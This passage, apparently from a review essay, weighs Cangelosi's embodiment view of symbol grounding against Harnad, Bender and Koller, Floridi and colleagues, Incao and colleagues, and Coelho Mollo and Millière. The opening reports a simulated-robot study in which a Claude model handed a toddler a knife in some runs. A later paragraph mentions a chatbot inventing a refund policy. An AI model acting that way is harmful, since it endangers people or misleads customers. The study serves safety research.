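Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, note that Astra has beaten the best vision-language-action models at handling objects. Their own experiments give more support to Cangelosi's worry. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first using written descriptions and then having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand what was around them. The smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But a model that avoids giving a toddler a knife in a written scenario,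 then does so when controlling a robot, has not reliably connected the words with what is in front of it.

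## Where other writers on grounding agree and disagree with him

Most writers on grounding share Cangelosi's view that a model trained only on text is missing something, but they disagree about what it is missing and whether a robot's body would supply it. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reject the shared view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, arguing that some text-only models already have internal states that are about the world.

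### Does a text-only model lack meaning?

Harnad thinks it does, for reasons close to Cangelosi's. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. Direct grounding means learning to recognize a kind of thing by interacting with it. For example, someone learning to sort mushrooms gets some wrong, is corrected, and gradually notices the features that separate the edible ones from the rest. Indirect grounding, which Cangelosi calls grounding transfer, means learning a word from a description made of words already grounded.

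A few grounded words can be used to define many others, because each newly defined word can appear in further definitions. Harnad and others have looked for the smallest set of words from which all the other words in a dictionary could be learned through their definitions. Harnad says this set may contain as few as 1,000 words, which are among those that children learn earliest.

Cangelosi helped develop this idea. He, Greco and Harnad built models that could learn a category such as "symmetric" either from examples, which the researchers called toil, or by combining the names of categories the models had already grounded, which they called symbolic theft. In *The adaptive advantage of symbolic theft over sensorimotor toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad (2002) add that learning from words saves a great deal of effort but still depends on direct experience.

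Harnad argues that a language model cannot learn even by indirect grounding, because it has no grounded words to start from. It recombines sentences written by people whose words are grounded, which he calls cheating. However, only the learner needs grounded words, not the source of the definition, so a chatbot could still teach new words to a person or a suitable robot. This suggests a way round the weakness Cangelosi admitted on the podcast, that nobody had shown how a robot that starts small could reach Alexa's range. The robot might learn 1,000 words through its body and the rest from a language model. Cangelosi's own experiments are a long way from the first part of that plan, since iCub learned the word "modi" and the counting network has only ten possible answers.

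The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reach the same verdict as Harnad without appealing to the body. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to convey with it. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. A model trained only to predict text sees the expressions but never the intentions. They argue that it therefore cannot learn which go together, however much text it sees.

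They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually poses as one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can only offer something like "Cool idea, great job!", and when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no idea what she means.

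Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and catapults, so the octopus's failure is no longer good evidence that a model lacks meaning. Their argument also applies only to models trained solely to predict text, and they accept that other kinds of training might teach a model some aspects of meaning. Developers train chatbots further on people's judgements of their answers, so ChatGPT arguably falls outside the argument.

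Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They draw a diagram of the routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult texts, but also has an arrow labelled "experience" that leads straight to the world. A model's route has no such arrow, and a person has to interpret its output. They count a model as reliable in a situation h when

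P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything it claims is among the things a well-informed person could have learned from reliable texts. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, its claim fell outside that set. This is a clear definition of a hallucination, but it does not show that models lack meaning. The missing arrow is an assumption built into the diagram, and the question is whether a model needs one.

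Coelho Mollo and Millière say it does not. They start from theories of how any internal state, such as activity in a brain cell, comes to represent something:

1. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. It must also have the function of carrying that information. It gets this function if evolution or learning preserved it because the information was useful. Some cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has made a mistake.
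3. Text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it live there. A model trained on text therefore has states that carry this information second-hand, much as most people know about enriched uranium only from others.
4. Developers train chatbots further to give answers that people judge to be accurate. This preserves states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.
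5. Therefore some states of a text-only model are about the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself for grounding. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal record of the board. When they changed a piece in this record from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match. Ordinary conversation has much looser rules than a game, as the two authors acknowledge, so this may happen only in limited areas.

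On their argument, whether a model's states are about anything depends on the model's history. They imagine an untrained model whose values match those of a trained chatbot by pure chance. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would not be about anything, because no learning had selected them. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to doubt the second step of the argument. Cangelosi might be sympathetic to the emphasis on history, since he also thinks it matters how a machine acquired its abilities.

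### Is a body necessary?

Harnad says it is, and he requires more than a camera. In the original Turing test, a machine has to converse in writing as well as a person does. Harnad prefers a robotic version, in which the machine must also match what people can do with the things they talk about. A vision-language model is still ungrounded by this standard, because it can name things but cannot act on them. The standard is stricter than the one in the article on ChatGPT that Cangelosi co-wrote, which requires only added senses, and closer to what he said on the podcast. Harnad also argues that Searle's Chinese room argument does not apply to a robot, because a person can carry out a program by hand but cannot take the place of a robot's sensors and limbs. That would help Cangelosi, since Searle's argument also challenges his remedy.

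Bender and Koller think a model needs something besides words that shows what people use the words for, but this need not involve a body. In one of their examples, a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees what they do when run. It would be unfair to expect this model to run a program. Examples of inputs and outputs would help it, but a body would not. They also think a model could learn more aspects of meaning from text combined with photographs.

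They come closest to Cangelosi when they discuss children. They cite a remark that Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German, even though they see plenty of pictures with the words. They also cite a study in which toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone behind a screen. Cangelosi similarly wants robots to begin by reading people's intentions from their gaze and behaviour. If this evidence is a good guide, a child's body may matter less for handling objects than for sharing a situation with someone who talks about them.

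Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that senses and movements connect words with the world. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for five different links: from a word to the thing itself, to sights and movements, to other words, to what a conversation partner means, and to a store of facts. They argue that only a link to the thing itself solves Harnad's problem. Connecting the word "football" with a memory of kicking links one internal state to another, but doesn't explain how the memory comes to be about kicking.

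This objection applies to Cangelosi's posture experiment, in which the program linked words with objects through artificial neurons that were all inside the robot. It is much weaker against Harnad's account of direct grounding, in which learners act on things and the results correct them. Coelho Mollo and Millière require this kind of learning history.

Cangelosi has not said whether a language model would need a body for its words to mean anything. In a 2021 review, he and Di Nuovo make the narrower claim that an artificial agent needs a body for advanced learning of abstract concepts.

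### Is adding a body enough?

Cangelosi's allies and opponents agree more on this question. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model breaks a request into simple steps and a robot carries them out. SayCan's developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded. The model's internal states therefore have the same history as before, and connecting it to the robot does not change what those states are about. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model of this kind as "bolted onto" a robot.

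They take a different view of vision-language-action models, because robot training changes the model itself. If an internal state helps the robot pick up a cup, training tends to preserve it because it carries information about the cup. They accept that this can strengthen grounding, and mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's models as examples. Although they call a body "neither necessary nor sufficient", they agree with Cangelosi that learning through one can help.

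Incao, Mazzola and colleagues, in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, ask for much more. They think a robot needs an active body, a history of its own experiences, and other people to share them with. They object to language models that move robots' bodies "as puppets". They argue that if someone shows you an Aramaic word and then the object it names, but you have never come across such an object, it is just one more symbol.

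They give the example of someone who has pushed things with both hands and elbows, and can therefore work out how to open a door while carrying the shopping. They also note that children aged five to seven can tell something about a box's weight by watching a person lift it. In their third example, a robot that fetches a kitchen utensil should consider whether the person asking is old enough to hold it safely.

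These ideas are close to Cangelosi's interest in child development and social learning, and Incao and colleagues cite a paper he co-wrote on the body's active role in thinking. But his robots have had nothing like the personal and social history that Incao and colleagues ask for. Like his premise about children, their argument does not show that a machine has to learn as people do.

Floridi and colleagues are more sceptical about robots. They cite a chapter by Anna Borghi and Cangelosi to support the view that meaning is partly bodily, so understanding "grasp" involves knowing what it is like to close one's fingers round something and adjust one's grip. But they deny that today's robots have this kind of knowledge, because robots process representations of sensor data rather than having experiences as people do. Cangelosi could not accept this without giving up the idea that his own robots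 ground their words. He would have good reason to resist it, since human nerves also turn light and pressure into signals, and Floridi and colleagues do not explain what a robot would need for its signals to count as experience. They leave open whether a more sophisticated robot could ground its words.

Cangelosi has not directly answered this question either. His remark that a physical robot cannot begin with GPT suggests he would not consider attaching a trained model to a robot enough.

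| Writer | Does a text-only model lack meaning? | Is a body necessary? | Is adding a body enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cangelosi | It lacks sensorimotor grounding (joint article on ChatGPT) | Yes, for advanced learning of abstract concepts | No direct answer |
| Harnad | Yes | Yes, and it must be able to act | Only if the robot learns its first words through it |
| Bender and Koller | Yes, if trained only to predict text | No, but something beyond text is | Not discussed |
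| Floridi and colleagues | Yes, it borrows meaning from people | Direct experience of the world is | Not with today's robots |
| Incao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, it also needs personal and social experience |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Not always | No | Not unless training through the body changes the model |

### A reply open to Cangelosi

Cangelosi does not appear to have answered Coelho Mollo and Millière, so the reply here is a reconstruction from his other views, with help from one of their critics.

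Cangelosi could use uranium as an example. People who have never seen uranium can still think about it because others have told them it is a heavy metal, and they have handled metal and lifted heavy things. A text-only model has no such experience on which to build this indirect grounding. Being told about things may extend a learner's existing connection with the world, but it is not obvious that it can create one.

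He could also question the claim that training on people's judgements connects a model with the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the theory behind this claim works for animals but not for chatbots. A frog that keeps mistaking shadows for flies goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks. A chatbot's mistake counts against it in training only if a person marks the answer down, so the model's connection with the world comes through the people who rate it. If most of them shared a false belief, training would favour the false answer. A robot learning to make tea is more like the frog, because whether the cup fills doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

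This reply has weaknesses. Children also learn from teachers who mark their work, and nobody concludes that their thoughts are only about the teacher's opinions. Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Bender and Koller accept that a learner that can interpret such tests has partial grounding. Cangelosi could not adopt all of Cojocariu's view, because it treats grounding as something that organisms achieve through experience, which seems to exclude robots too.

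Cangelosi would be safer granting the conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, and they compare the models' states to brain cells that represent edges without understanding them. Cangelosi could accept that a chatbot has states that are about cups and still say that it does not fully understand the word "cup". But he has presented the symbol grounding problem as the reason machines fall short of full understanding. If a text-only model can solve it, he needs a separate argument that full understanding requires a body.
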